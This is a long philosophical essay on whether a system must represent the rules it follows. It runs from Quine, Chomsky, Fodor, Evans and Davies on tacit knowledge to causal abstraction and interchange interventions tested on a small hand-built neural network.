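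Quine asks what evidence could show which grammar speakers have in mind. Suppose one grammar divides "Mary saw Tom" into "Mary" and "saw Tom", while another divides it into "Mary saw" and "Tom". Quine says that asking native speakers for the real parts won't help, because we don't yet know what our own question means. Chomsky's claim about what speakers have in mind adds something only if there are rival grammars of about equal simplicity. If only one manageable grammar is likely to fit a whole language, as someone might reply to Quine, linguists could go on looking for the simplest grammar that fits without Chomsky's claim.

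Quine allows that the question may be meaningful, since speakers might reveal a preference through the inferences or transformations they accept, rather than through their judgements of which strings are sentences. For example, English speakers take "Mary saw Tom, and Ann did too" to imply that Ann saw Tom. In a grammar that treats "saw Tom" as a unit, "did" can stand for that unit, whereas the rival grammar needs an extra rule. This is some evidence for the first grammar, but not proof, since the rival's defenders could add the rule.

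Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, answers Quine by separating what a claim means from how anyone could test it. If it is clear what would make a claim true, it has content even if no one can test it today. He also points out that psychologists already choose between theories that predict the same behaviour. If one theory calculates response times from an equation and another derives the same times from the number of steps in the process, psychologists would prefer the second. Many philosophers believe that Chomsky met Quine's challenge, though King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues that he did not. One can also answer Quine by appealing to the causal structure inside the speaker, without supposing that the speaker stores any rules.

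Pylyshyn sides with Chomsky about realism but complains that Chomsky never made clear what it means for a speaker to "contain" rules. The claim could be any of these:

- The rules as a whole describe what the speaker does.
- Each rule corresponds to something separate in the speaker. A theory with thirty rules then makes a different claim from one with forty, even if both allow the same sentences. Evidence might come from people who gain or lose one rule at a time, as drivers do when a traffic law changes.
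- The symbols within each rule, and the way they are arranged, also correspond to physical states and relations in the speaker. Pylyshyn says this amounts to writing the rule down inside the system, and he calls such rules "explicitly encoded".

Only explicitly encoded rules could meet the strict requirement. A calculator might have one circuit that produces carries and another that adds digits, and a technician could disable either alone. Each rule would correspond to a separate part, but the calculator still wouldn't contain a statement of any rule.

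### What Fodor required

Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with the idea that thinking needs inner representations, wrote in a 1975 book that there is "no computation without representation". Geiger, Harding and Icard quote this slogan in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) when they discuss the view that a system implements a computation only if its states have the right meanings. Many readers take the slogan to imply that the system must also represent the rules of the computation.

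Fodor's early work encourages that reading. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a 1968 paper in which he explains tying one's shoes by imagining a little man in the head who has a shoe-tying manual and carries out its instructions. The little man is a metaphor, but Fodor did mean that the mind represents the instructions. He argued that if the machine that best simulates a person tying shoes runs through certain instructions, we can infer that the person tacitly knows them, because similar effects have similar causes.

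This argument is weak if the simulation only has to match behaviour. The Danish schoolboys, for instance, produce the same English from different rules. Fodor could require the best simulation to match the inner process as well, but then we would need to know about the process before drawing the inference.

By 1988 Fodor had a clearly different position. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn defend "classical" theories, on which the mind works by transforming structured symbols, against "connectionist" theories, which model the mind as a neural network. They call it "simply untrue" that a classical mind must look up explicit rules, as connectionists had often assumed. A classical machine must explicitly represent its data, the symbols it writes down and transforms, but it needn't represent its program. For instance, a classical program that analyses sentences must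 represent the structure of each sentence, but it needn't contain a statement of the grammar. Engineers could wire in the entire program, provided that it never has to change or examine itself.

Fodor and Pylyshyn base their case for represented data on patterns in what people can think. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explain this by supposing that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, are made of the same parts in different arrangements. They explain reasoning similarly. A person who believes "P and Q" can conclude "P", whatever P and Q are about, because a single process detaches one part from any structure of that form. The process needs a structured symbol to work on, but the process itself could be built into the machinery. So the slogan is best read as the claim that a computation needs represented data.

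Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks lack the means to store and apply rules, so good evidence that people consult explicit rules would count against connectionism. Today's language models follow typed instructions, which shows that a network can apply a stated rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that such a network does this by implementing a classical machine, a possibility they allowed.

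### Why some rules have to be wired in

Lewis Carroll's short dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" also gives a logical reason not to require every rule to be stored. The Tortoise accepts two premises but won't draw the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if the first two are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise accepts that as well, and still won't draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever, because the Tortoise lacks the step from premises to conclusion, and another premise doesn't supply it.

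An adding machine that had to look up every rule would be stuck in the same way:

1. To deal with a column that comes to 12, the machine looks up the rule "if a column comes to more than nine, carry one".
2. To apply that rule, it must know what to do with an "if" rule. It looks up "to apply an 'if' rule, check the first part and, if it is true, do the second".
3. To apply *that* rule it must look up another, and so on, so it never carries the one.

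Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the machine can get started only if it applies some rule without looking up how, and they say that all classical theorists accept this. A real processor stops the regress because its circuits respond to the number that means "add" by adding. Cummins makes the related point that putting a rule in a computer's memory does nothing unless the machine also reaches the rule and carries it out.

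The regress shows that not all of a system's rules can be stored, but it doesn't show which ones are wired in. A brain might store an entire grammar and have wired-in machinery only for reading and applying it. Fodor's little man could work the same way, because his manual describes shoe-tying in terms of elementary operations that the nerves and muscles can perform without another manual.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar objection to the idea that understanding a language means knowing its rules. If the rules are themselves written in a language, it seems that the speaker must already understand that second language. Someone who believes in stored grammars can reply that nobody has to understand the inner language. The brain only has to respond to the symbols in the right way, as a processor responds to commands. This seems a good reply, but anyone who gives it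 accepts that the most basic kind of understanding does not consist in consulting a rule.

### Information that no part of the system states

Systems can also make extensive use of information that they never explicitly represent. Cummins gives the example of a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits and always checks the power supply before the capacitors. If it is now checking a capacitor, it has already found that the power supply works. Its memory need not contain a record of this. The programmer can rely on it when writing the next instruction, because the program couldn't have reached this point otherwise.

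Another of his examples is a set of directions to his house, such as "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." Anyone who follows the directions will get there, and the directions would be wrong if they led somewhere else. But they don't specify the house's location, and nobody could work it out from them without checking a map or walking the route. Part of the information is in the streets, so the directions stop working if the neighbours move the car.

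Dennett distinguishes three ways a system can represent something, and Spitzer defends the distinction. A system represents something *explicitly* if it contains a token that expresses it and can read that token. It represents something *implicitly* if that thing follows logically from what it represents explicitly. For example, a person who has learned only the axioms of geometry implicitly represents its theorems, including those that nobody has ever proved. A system represents something *tacitly* if that thing is built into how the system works, as the rules of addition are built into a calculator. Cummins, Fodor and Pylyshyn often use "implicit" for what Dennett calls tacit, which makes their disagreements look larger than they are. The directions to the house don't fit neatly into any of Dennett's categories, since the location neither follows logically from the directions nor is built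 into the person using them.

A female cricket finds a mate by picking out the song of a male of her own species and moving towards it. Spitzer recounts the philosopher Andy Clark's description of research by Barbara Webb, according to which one special-purpose mechanism handles recognising the song, locating its source and planning a route. The cricket's tracheal tube (part of her breathing system) transmits sound best at the frequency of her species' song, and each burst of song makes her turn and move a little. "Approach only your own species" is a true description of what she does, but much of that selectivity is built into the shape of the tube rather than stored as a rule.

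Does it make any difference whether a rule is stored or built in, if the system does the same thing either way? Cummins compares three ways of coming to check the plug when an appliance won't start:

- A novice believes that unplugged appliances don't start, and works out from this that it would be a good idea to check the plug.
- An expert has memorised the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug".
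- A program contains the same rule as an instruction, and simply carries it out.

The novice is likely to be slower than the expert and to make different mistakes. But the novice can also use the belief for other purposes, such as deciding to unplug a heater to make sure it stays off. The philosopher Gareth Evans, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that every belief must be able to serve many different projects. A program's instruction can't do this. The program never reasons about the instruction or checks it against evidence, and Cummins concludes that carrying out a rule is not a way of knowing or believing it.

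An ordinary computer stores its instructions, but Cummins argues that whether the system represents them depends on which system we mean. When a chess program runs on a general-purpose computer, another program called an interpreter may read its instructions and carry them out. The interpreter represents those instructions, while the chess program represents the positions of the pieces. Similarly, a stored-program computer that adds represents the rules of addition only if we count the part that reads the rules as part of the system. A chip with the same chess program wired into it would play the same moves by the same steps, but nothing would represent the program's instructions.

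### Three conditions for representing something

These examples rely on a rough sense of what it is to represent something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to make this precise enough to test on neural networks. Imagine that a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. To find out whether this is right, we need to know what it would be for the model's activations to represent a word as a verb. Harding gives three conditions:

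- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. The carry in a calculator meets all three. It indicates whether a column adds up to more than nine, the next column uses it, and a fault could set it to 0 when it should be 1.

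It is less obvious what the conditions imply about rules. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a standard measure of information that helps here. The *mutual information* between an inner state *R* and a property *z* is

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *z*),

where *H*(*R*) measures how unpredictable *R* is on average, and *H*(*R* | *z*) measures how unpredictable it still is to someone who knows *z*. Suppose a calculator adds two digits, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Of the hundred possible pairs, 45 produce a carry, so *H* for the carry is about 0.99 bits, almost as much as for a coin toss. Anyone who knows whether the digits come to more than nine can predict the carry perfectly, so the second term is zero and the carry has 0.99 bits of information about that property. The wiring, however, is the same for all hundred pairs. It is perfectly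 predictable, so both terms are zero and it carries no information about the digits.

This doesn't show that a calculator fails to represent its wired-in rules, because a stored rule gets the same result. The command that means "add" also stays the same while the computer adds a hundred pairs of digits, so we can find information in it only by considering other commands that the memory might have held. The command then carries information about whether the machine will add or subtract, but the wiring does too if we consider other ways the calculator might have been wired.

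*Use* better distinguishes the stored command from the wiring. The processor takes the stored command as an input, and would act differently if the command were different. The calculator's second column takes the carry as an input, but no part of the calculator takes the wiring as an input. Someone who agrees with Spitzer that circuits are tacit representations could say that the calculator uses the information in its wiring just by running, but that stretches the meaning of "use" a long way. Cummins remarks that a rubber band represents the rule "if pulled, then stretch" only in a "degenerate sense", and Spitzer needs her condition about function to exclude rubber bands.

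*Misrepresentation* is harder to apply. Suppose a programmer stores the rule "if a column comes to more than *eight*, carry one", so that the computer gives 19 as the sum of 4 and 5. The stored rule is wrong about addition. A badly designed circuit could give 19 too, and we could say either that it misrepresents addition or just that it doesn't add properly. In both cases, 19 is a mistake only because the machine is supposed to add. Geiger and colleagues notice a similar problem with networks. If a network departs from a simple algorithm on one input, we can write a slightly more complicated algorithm that includes the departure, which the network follows without error. To say that one of the network's states is wrong, we need a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm.

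Not everyone thinks a separate condition about error is necessary. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation, and the possibility of error isn't among them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls such a condition redundant for its own purposes. Without an error condition, the case against counting wired-in rules as representations depends on *Use*, and therefore on whether anything in the system reads the rule.

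Harding's conditions apply to activations, which change from one input to the next. A trained network's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, so they are more like the calculator's wiring. A researcher who shows that a network's activations meet the three conditions has usually found some of the data the network works on, not a statement of its rules.

### Where the requirement still applies

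The strict requirement fails as a general condition on following an algorithm. A wired-in calculator goes through the steps of column addition without storing the rules, and because of the regress, every system that consults rules must also have rules that it doesn't consult. Counting only stored rules as "followed" would imply that a computer stops following its chess program when an engineer builds the program into a chip's wiring, even though every step stays the same.

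The requirement still holds for the more specific claim that a system consults a rule, which researchers can test. Pylyshyn contrasts early vision with Sherlock Holmes. The visual system works out the shapes of objects as if it assumed that light usually comes from above. That "assumption" affects only early vision, and no new belief about the scene will change it. Holmes also relies on assumptions when he interprets clues, but if he gets a good reason to doubt one, he will revise it and draw different conclusions. Pylyshyn takes this sensitivity to other beliefs as evidence of explicit representation. A lack of sensitivity is weaker evidence that no rule is stored, because a brain could store a rule of grammar where the speaker's other beliefs can't affect it.

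Fodor's weaker requirement, that a system must represent the data it computes with, has also not been refuted. The calculator meets it, but the mousetrap and the rubber band do not. A further question is whether a system's states must stand for something in order for it to implement an algorithm, or need only cause one another in the right pattern. A version of the problem about rules also arises for AI systems when they pursue an objective that they may not store anywhere.

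Quine's demand for evidence is most pressing when a grammar's rules are wired into the speaker's brain rather than stored there. A neuroscientist might one day find and read a stored grammar, but a wired-in grammar has no text to read. Anyone who prefers it to a rival that allows the same sentences therefore has to argue from how the speaker's inner states affect one another.

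## The view that a matching causal structure is enough

In the 1980s, the philosophers Gareth Evans, Martin Davies and Christopher Peacocke developed the view that a system follows a set of rules if the causes of its behaviour have the same structure as the rules, whether or not it stores a statement of them. Suppose two people read every word aloud in the same way, but one works from spelling rules and the other has memorised each word separately. On this view, there is a fact about which of them follows the rules, even if neither can say how they do it.

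### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans (1981), in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, imagines a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. If *a* refers to John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald. Evans compares two theories of what the sentences mean:

- T1 has a hundred axioms, each of which gives the meaning of one sentence.
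- T2 has twenty-one axioms. Ten say what the names refer to, ten say what the predicates are true of, and one says that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate is true of the thing its name refers to.

T1 and T2 give every sentence the same meaning, so both fit any competent speaker. Quine had asked what could then make one right and the other wrong. Evans answers that speakers who agree about all hundred sentences may differ in the inner states that produce their understanding. T1 requires a hundred such states, one for each sentence, while T2 requires twenty, one for each word. If T2 is true of a speaker, two of these states help cause the reaction to each sentence, and each state helps cause the reactions to ten sentences.

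Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, sets out the evidence Evans had in mind, which comes from how speakers learn a language and how they lose parts of it. Ten sentences can use each of the twenty words once. Someone who learns those ten and then understands the other ninety without help has probably learned the words rather than whole sentences. If a speaker forgets what *Fa* means through illness or injury, T1 gives no reason to expect trouble with any other sentence, but T2 suggests that the speaker will also have lost the other nine sentences about John, the other nine about baldness, or all eighteen.

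Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would answer the question. Wright disagrees because he thinks we would use evidence about learning and loss to decide which account of the brain to accept. But the two kinds of evidence may not be entirely separate, because a neuroscientist who could switch off one state at a time would be producing evidence about loss.

Evans says that a speaker with the right states has tacit knowledge of T2, but he denies that these states are beliefs because, unlike beliefs, they can't serve many different projects. A state whose only effect is to help someone understand sentences containing *a* is more like the state of a rat that just avoids a food that once made it sick.

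Weiss (2004), in *Knowledge of Meaning*, defends the idea that speakers genuinely know what words mean even if they can't state it. Thornton (2020), in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, doubts that Evans's states are knowledge of any kind, because the speaker need not grasp the concepts in the theory. But a speaker's states could have the structure of T2 whether or not they count as knowledge, and the structure is what matters for deciding which rules the speaker follows.

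### Syst and List

In his encyclopedia entry on explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge, Davies describes two systems that read aloud strings such as "bat". Each string has one of five initial consonants, one of five vowels and one of five final consonants, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings.

*Syst* has fifteen rules, one for each letter in each position. To pronounce "bat", it applies its rules for *b* in first position, *a* in second and *t* in third, then combines the three sounds. *List* has 125 entries, each with a complete pronunciation, and it pronounces "bat" by looking up the entry for that string. Syst and List pronounce every string alike, so the fifteen rules fit the pronunciations of both.

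Twenty-five of the strings begin with *b*. The same rule helps cause Syst's pronunciation of each one, whereas List uses a different entry each time. Budding (2025) quotes Davies's test for such cases in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. When several inputs and outputs share a pattern, Davies asks whether the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all of them. Syst passes this test for the pattern "strings that begin with *b* get a *b* sound first", and List fails it.

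The difference shows up when something changes:

| What happens | Effect on Syst | Effect on List |
|---|---|---|
| It loses one rule or one entry | It can't pronounce 25 strings | It can't pronounce 1 string |
| It loses two rules (one for a first consonant, one for a vowel) or two entries | It can't pronounce 45 strings | It can't pronounce 2 strings |
| Someone revises one rule or one entry | 25 pronunciations change | 1 pronunciation changes |
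| It has so far acquired only what it needs for five strings that share no letter in the same position | It can already pronounce all 125 | It can pronounce those 5 |

(The figure of 45 is 25 + 25 − 5, because five strings contain both the consonant and the vowel.)

Davies calls his general requirement the *mirror constraint*. *Simulation vs. Theory Theory* (Heal, 1994) explains that, for each proposition in a theory, the person must contain a separate element that helps produce the relevant conclusions. The pattern of causes among these elements must duplicate the pattern of logical relations in the theory. The correct pronunciation of "bat" follows logically from three of the fifteen rules, so three corresponding states in Syst should jointly cause that pronunciation.

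The mirror constraint leaves open how a system holds its rules. Syst might store them as text and look them up, or it might have fifteen circuits and no text. A calculator with the rules of addition wired in can therefore follow them. The constraint also rules out List. The view that capturing the behaviour is enough can rule out List only by counting the effects of damage as behaviour. On Davies's view, those effects are evidence about the inner causes, and the inner causes make the description correct, so Syst would have been following fifteen rules even if it had never malfunctioned.

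### Losing the right sentences for the wrong reason

Patterns of loss can be misleading evidence of how a speaker stores meanings, as Davies showed in his 1987 paper on tacit knowledge with an example that Thornton recounts. In the example, a speaker of Evans's language stores a hundred separate meanings, as in T1. The speaker keeps them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, which need two nutrients to survive. One nutrient flows along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other flows down the columns, which correspond to predicates. If the supply to the row for *a* fails, the speaker forgets all ten sentences about John at once. A speaker who lost one axiom of T2 would forget exactly the same sentences.

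But the nutrients have nothing to do with what the sentences mean, and Davies denies that this speaker tacitly knows T2. He therefore looks at revision as well as loss. Suppose a speaker discovers that *Fa* is about Jack, not John. A speaker with a single state for *a* will then reinterpret all ten sentences containing *a*, while the speaker with the grid will correct only one cell.

Revision can also distinguish T2 from a third theory, T3, which has no separate axiom for combining names with predicates. Instead, each of its ten predicate axioms includes its own rule for combining the predicate with a name. T3 has twenty axioms to T2's twenty-one, which presumably explains the "five per cent difference" in the subtitle of Davies's paper. If speakers began using every sentence to mean its opposite, so that *Fa* now meant that John is *not* bald, a speaker with a separate state for combining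 words could adapt by changing that one state, but a speaker who fits T3 would have to change ten states.

Thornton asks why there couldn't be a version of the nutrient story for revision too, and it seems that there could. List could have a clerk who, whenever someone changes the sound of the first *b* in one entry, makes the same change in the other twenty-four. List would then pass the test of revision, although it would still use only the entry for "bat" when it pronounces "bat". If someone changed one entry while the clerk was away, only one pronunciation would change.

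Davies can handle this case, because his test concerns what leads from each string to its sound, and the clerk plays no part in that. But then revision, like loss, is only evidence for a common cause and can't define one. Davies also wants the common cause to be sensitive to the information in the system, which the nutrients are not. Thornton doubts, more generally, that Davies has explained what makes a process informational and not merely causal.

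### Peacocke's level 1.5

In *Explanation in Computational Psychology*, Peacocke (1986) adds a "level 1.5" between Marr's computational and algorithmic levels. A description at this level specifies the information the system draws on to compute the function, but not the steps by which it uses that information.

Syst and List compute the same function, so they are alike at the computational level. They differ at level 1.5 because Syst draws on fifteen facts about letters and List draws on 125 facts about strings. One version of Syst could work from left to right, and another could always deal with the vowel first. These two versions draw on the same fifteen facts, so they are alike at level 1.5 and differ only in their algorithms.

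The same thing happens in ordinary arithmetic. To add 27 and 35, one person might use column addition, which starts on the right. Another might start on the left, adding 2 tens and 3 tens to get 5 tens, then 7 and 5 to get 12, and then adding the extra ten to get 6 tens. Both get 62, and both rely on the facts that 7 + 5 = 12, 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 1 = 6. If they both forgot what 7 + 5 is, they would get stuck on the same sums.

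Evidence from learning, loss and revision can therefore show that a speaker has a separate state for each word, and so that T2 is a better description than T1, but not whether the speaker deals with the name before the predicate. To say that a system implements a particular algorithm, we also need its intermediate results and the order of its inner states to match the algorithm's. For example, we would need to find out whether the person adding has reached "5 tens" before adding 7 and 5. A matching causal structure may be enough, but only if it matches in as much detail as the description claims.

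### Wright's objections to Evans

Wright accepts that findings about learning and loss would be significant, but he objects to inferring from them, as Evans wants to, that speakers' states correspond to axioms about what words mean.

Suppose we keep T1, the list of a hundred meanings, and add notes about causes, such as that a single brain state helps cause the speaker's understanding of every sentence containing *a*. The list and notes together account for all the evidence without mentioning what *a* refers to. So why prefer T2? According to Thornton, the philosopher Alexander Miller replies that any theory constrained to yield the right meanings for sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms state.

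The objection does not undermine the main claim, whether or not Miller's reply works. Someone who accepts the notes already accepts that twenty states, not a hundred, produce the speaker's understanding. The remaining dispute is whether the state for *a* stands for John or just has certain effects, which is the question about represented data that Fodor's weaker requirement raises.

Wright also notices that Evans counts twenty states although T2 has twenty-one axioms. The axiom for combining names with predicates has no state of its own, because anyone with the other twenty dispositions can already combine words correctly. Wright concludes that Evans hasn't given a satisfactory interpretation of T2. This is a fair criticism of Evans's original account, and Davies's treatment of revision seems to be the right way to fix it. If no single change in the speaker could alter how all the words combine,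 T3 is the better description, since T2 is correct only of a speaker who has a twenty-first state.

Wright also objects that Evans's definitions are circular. Evans says that a speaker tacitly knows that *a* refers to John if, on hearing *a* joined to a predicate he or she tacitly understands, the speaker is disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John is as the predicate says. He then explains tacit understanding of a predicate in terms of tacit understanding of names. Wright grants that this reflects how we ordinarily think about understanding words, but he thinks we should be able to describe when a disposition will show itself without relying on another disposition whose description relies on the first. The mirror constraint avoids this circularity because we apply it by starting from judgements about whole sentences, which we can describe without mentioning tacit knowledge,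 and finding out which of them share a cause.

Wright's last complaint is that, if Evans is right, theorists need data about how people learn and lose language before they can decide which categories of word to recognise. In practice, philosophers have mostly taken their categories from the logician Gottlob Frege and relied on their own intuitions about meaning. Wright admits that this may only show that they haven't taken in the consequences of Evans's view. The complaint supports collecting the data more than it supports rejecting the view.

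Wright's own proposal starts from homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way home from an unfamiliar place, we could first write a program, without doing experiments, that would guide a device home using the information a pigeon can sense. Experimenters could then test whether pigeons embody the program. Unlike Evans's account, this approach does not require brain states to correspond one to one with the program's axioms. It also does not require us to suppose that the pigeon believes anything.

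Defenders of Evans and Davies reply that Wright's proposal presupposes the mirror constraint and so can't replace it. They seem to have a point, because two programs might guide a pigeon home by the same route from each starting point, and an experimenter who wants to know which one the pigeon embodies needs some condition that relates the programs to the pigeon's inner states. Wright himself says that philosophers urgently need to clarify what it is for a system to embody information.

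### A spare heart

Heal raises a different problem, which is that the mirror constraint may be too permissive. She was writing about how people predict one another's thoughts. Some philosophers think we make these predictions with a tacit theory of the mind. Others think we simulate the other person by running our own mind "off line", with pretend beliefs as input. Heal argues that Davies's account of tacit knowledge makes these two views hard to distinguish.

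Her example is a person who predicts how other people's hearts will behave by experimenting on a spare heart. When the person wonders what climbing three flights of stairs will do to someone's heart, an unconscious mechanism feeds suitable inputs to the spare one, and the answer "120 beats per minute" comes to mind. The size of the spare heart affects one group of answers, the springiness of its muscle affects another, and so on. If an illness changed one of these features, the whole group of answers that depends on it would change, just as if the person had revised one axiom of a theory of hearts. So on Davies's account, the person has a tacit theory of hearts just because they have a spare heart to experiment on.

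Someone who accepts the mirror constraint could accept this result, as Heal does for the sake of argument. It doesn't follow that everybody with a heart has a theory of hearts, because Davies also requires the system's inputs and outputs to represent something. The person's questions and answers are about hearts, whereas an ordinary heart just receives blood and pumps it out. Still, "tacit theory" now covers any mechanism with parts in the right causal arrangement. Anyone who finds that too generous has to add a condition on the form of the inner states. Heal considers requiring them to be like sentences, but suspects that philosophers would disagree about exactly what this means and that it might be unclear whether brain states meet the condition.

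### What counts as one common cause

The mirror constraint requires us to count causes. Under T2, one state underlies ten sentences, while under T1 there are ten states, so the constraint is only as clear as the difference between one state and ten. Wright noticed this early, remarking that Evans never makes clear what would make two brain states the same or different.

Even Syst and List can be hard to classify. If List runs on electricity, its power supply is a common cause of all 125 pronunciations, but this doesn't mean that List follows one rule. Like the nutrients, the power supply has to be excluded because it keeps the entries working without affecting which sound goes with which letter. Now suppose Syst has two copies of its rule for a first *b*, one for use before *a* and *e* and the other for use before the remaining vowels. Does it have one rule for *b*, or two that happen to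 agree? If one copy is damaged, Syst loses the pronunciations of ten strings, and if the other is damaged, it loses fifteen. If instead both copies work on every string and either is sufficient, Syst loses none when one copy is damaged.

Neural networks make the problem worse because they usually represent something by a pattern of activation across many units, and the pattern shifts with the context. For example, "coffee" gets a slightly different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Davies therefore argued in 1990 that such networks lack tacit knowledge, because if inputs with something in common share no exact inner property, nothing ensures that a single mechanism will handle them all.

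Budding thinks this is too strict for today's language models, and that it is enough for similar inputs to produce patterns close to one another. Her main evidence comes from Kevin Meng and colleagues, who altered the weights of a language model so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new answer to many rewordings of the question, and its answers about unrelated facts mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what one would expect if all its answers about the tower's location depended on a single state.

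As Budding says, the evidence is preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over to rewordings, and some affected other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. The network might hold the fact in several layers, or the edits might override the original state instead of changing it. Budding concludes that the idea of a common cause needs further study in networks like these.

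Closeness is also a matter of degree, and neither Davies nor Budding says how close two patterns must be, or how many rewordings an edit must affect, for us to conclude that one state is at work rather than several. Researchers who study networks have since tried to replace such judgements with a formal definition, under which a match depends on what happens when they intervene on particular states.

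## How causal abstraction makes the match precise

If a calculator implements column addition, forcing the carry to 0 while it adds 27 and 35 should change the display from 62 to 52. *Causal abstraction* extends this test to every variable in an algorithm. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed system when corresponding interventions on both have corresponding effects. The idea comes from research on when simple and detailed causal models of the same thing, such as the weather, agree. Geiger and colleagues use it to say what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm. They call their condition "No Computation without Abstraction", after Fodor's slogan about representation.

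### The condition

Their main example is a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of objects, perhaps two shapes and two faces, and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. People and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons, for instance, have not shown that they can.

The obvious method is to compare the first pair, compare the second pair, and then compare the two results. Geiger and colleagues write it as a circuit with seven variables:

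- *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and *A*₄ are the inputs, each 0 or 1.
- *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, and 0 otherwise.
- *B*₂ is 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, and 0 otherwise.
- *C*, the answer, is 1 (yes) if *B*₁ = *B*₂, and 0 (no) otherwise.

This is a *causal model*, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that sets its value from the values of others. To intervene on the model, we replace a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and run the rest as usual. For example, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give *B*₁ = 0, *B*₂ = 1 and *C* = 0. If we set *B*₂ to 0, it no longer depends on *A*₃ and *A*₄, and *C* becomes 1 because *B*₁ and *B*₂ are now equal.

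Let *L* be a detailed system and *H* an algorithm, both written as causal models. Two functions connect them. The first, τ, translates states of *L* into states of *H*, and the second, ω, translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. Write Run(*L*, *i*) for the state that *L* reaches under the intervention *i*. Then *H* is an abstraction of *L* if

τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

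for every intervention *i* that ω translates. On the left, we intervene on the system, let it run and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same state. In the calculator, *i* might be holding a wire at a low voltage and ω(*i*) would be setting the carry to 0. Both routes lead to 52.

Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so a system that meets this condition must also fit the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a description of behaviour can itself be a causal model, in which an input causes an output with nothing in between. Fit is therefore the least demanding case of the same condition. A more detailed algorithm has more variables to intervene on, so it can be wrong in more ways.

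### A small network that implements the circuit

Geiger and colleagues design a thirteen-unit network by hand to show how this works. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit after the inputs applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. The units in the first hidden layer are

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

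So *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the size of the difference between the first two inputs, and *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the size of the difference between the last two. The second hidden layer compares these differences and also passes them on:

*k*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), *k*₂ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂), *k*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂), *k*₄ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄).

The output is

*y* = ReLU(*k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄),

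and we read 0 as yes and anything above 0 as no.

| Case | Inputs | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs same | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Yes |
| One pair different | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 | No |
| Both pairs different | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 | Yes |

The output formula needs its minus signs. With +0.99 in both places, the output for two different pairs would be 1.98 and the answer would wrongly be no.

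To match the network to the circuit, we pair each *A* with an input and *C* with the output. We pair *B*₁ with *h*₁ and *h*₂ together, and read *B*₁ as 1 if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal and 0 if they aren't. We do the same for *B*₂ with *h*₃ and *h*₄. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

The inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give the answer no. We can intervene on this run by replacing *h*₁ and *h*₂ with their values from a run on 1, 1, 0, 0, where both are 0. All four units in the first hidden layer are then 0, so the output is 0 and the answer changes to yes. The corresponding intervention on the circuit sets *B*₁ to 1. Since *B*₂ is already 1, the circuit's answer also changes to yes.

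A swap like this is an *interchange intervention*. The experimenter runs the system on a *base* input, but sets some inner states to the values they would have for another input, the *source*. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger version of the network, which compares three shapes instead of 0s and 1s, and used a program to check it against the algorithm. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to choose a base and one source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources. The network and the algorithm agreed in every case.

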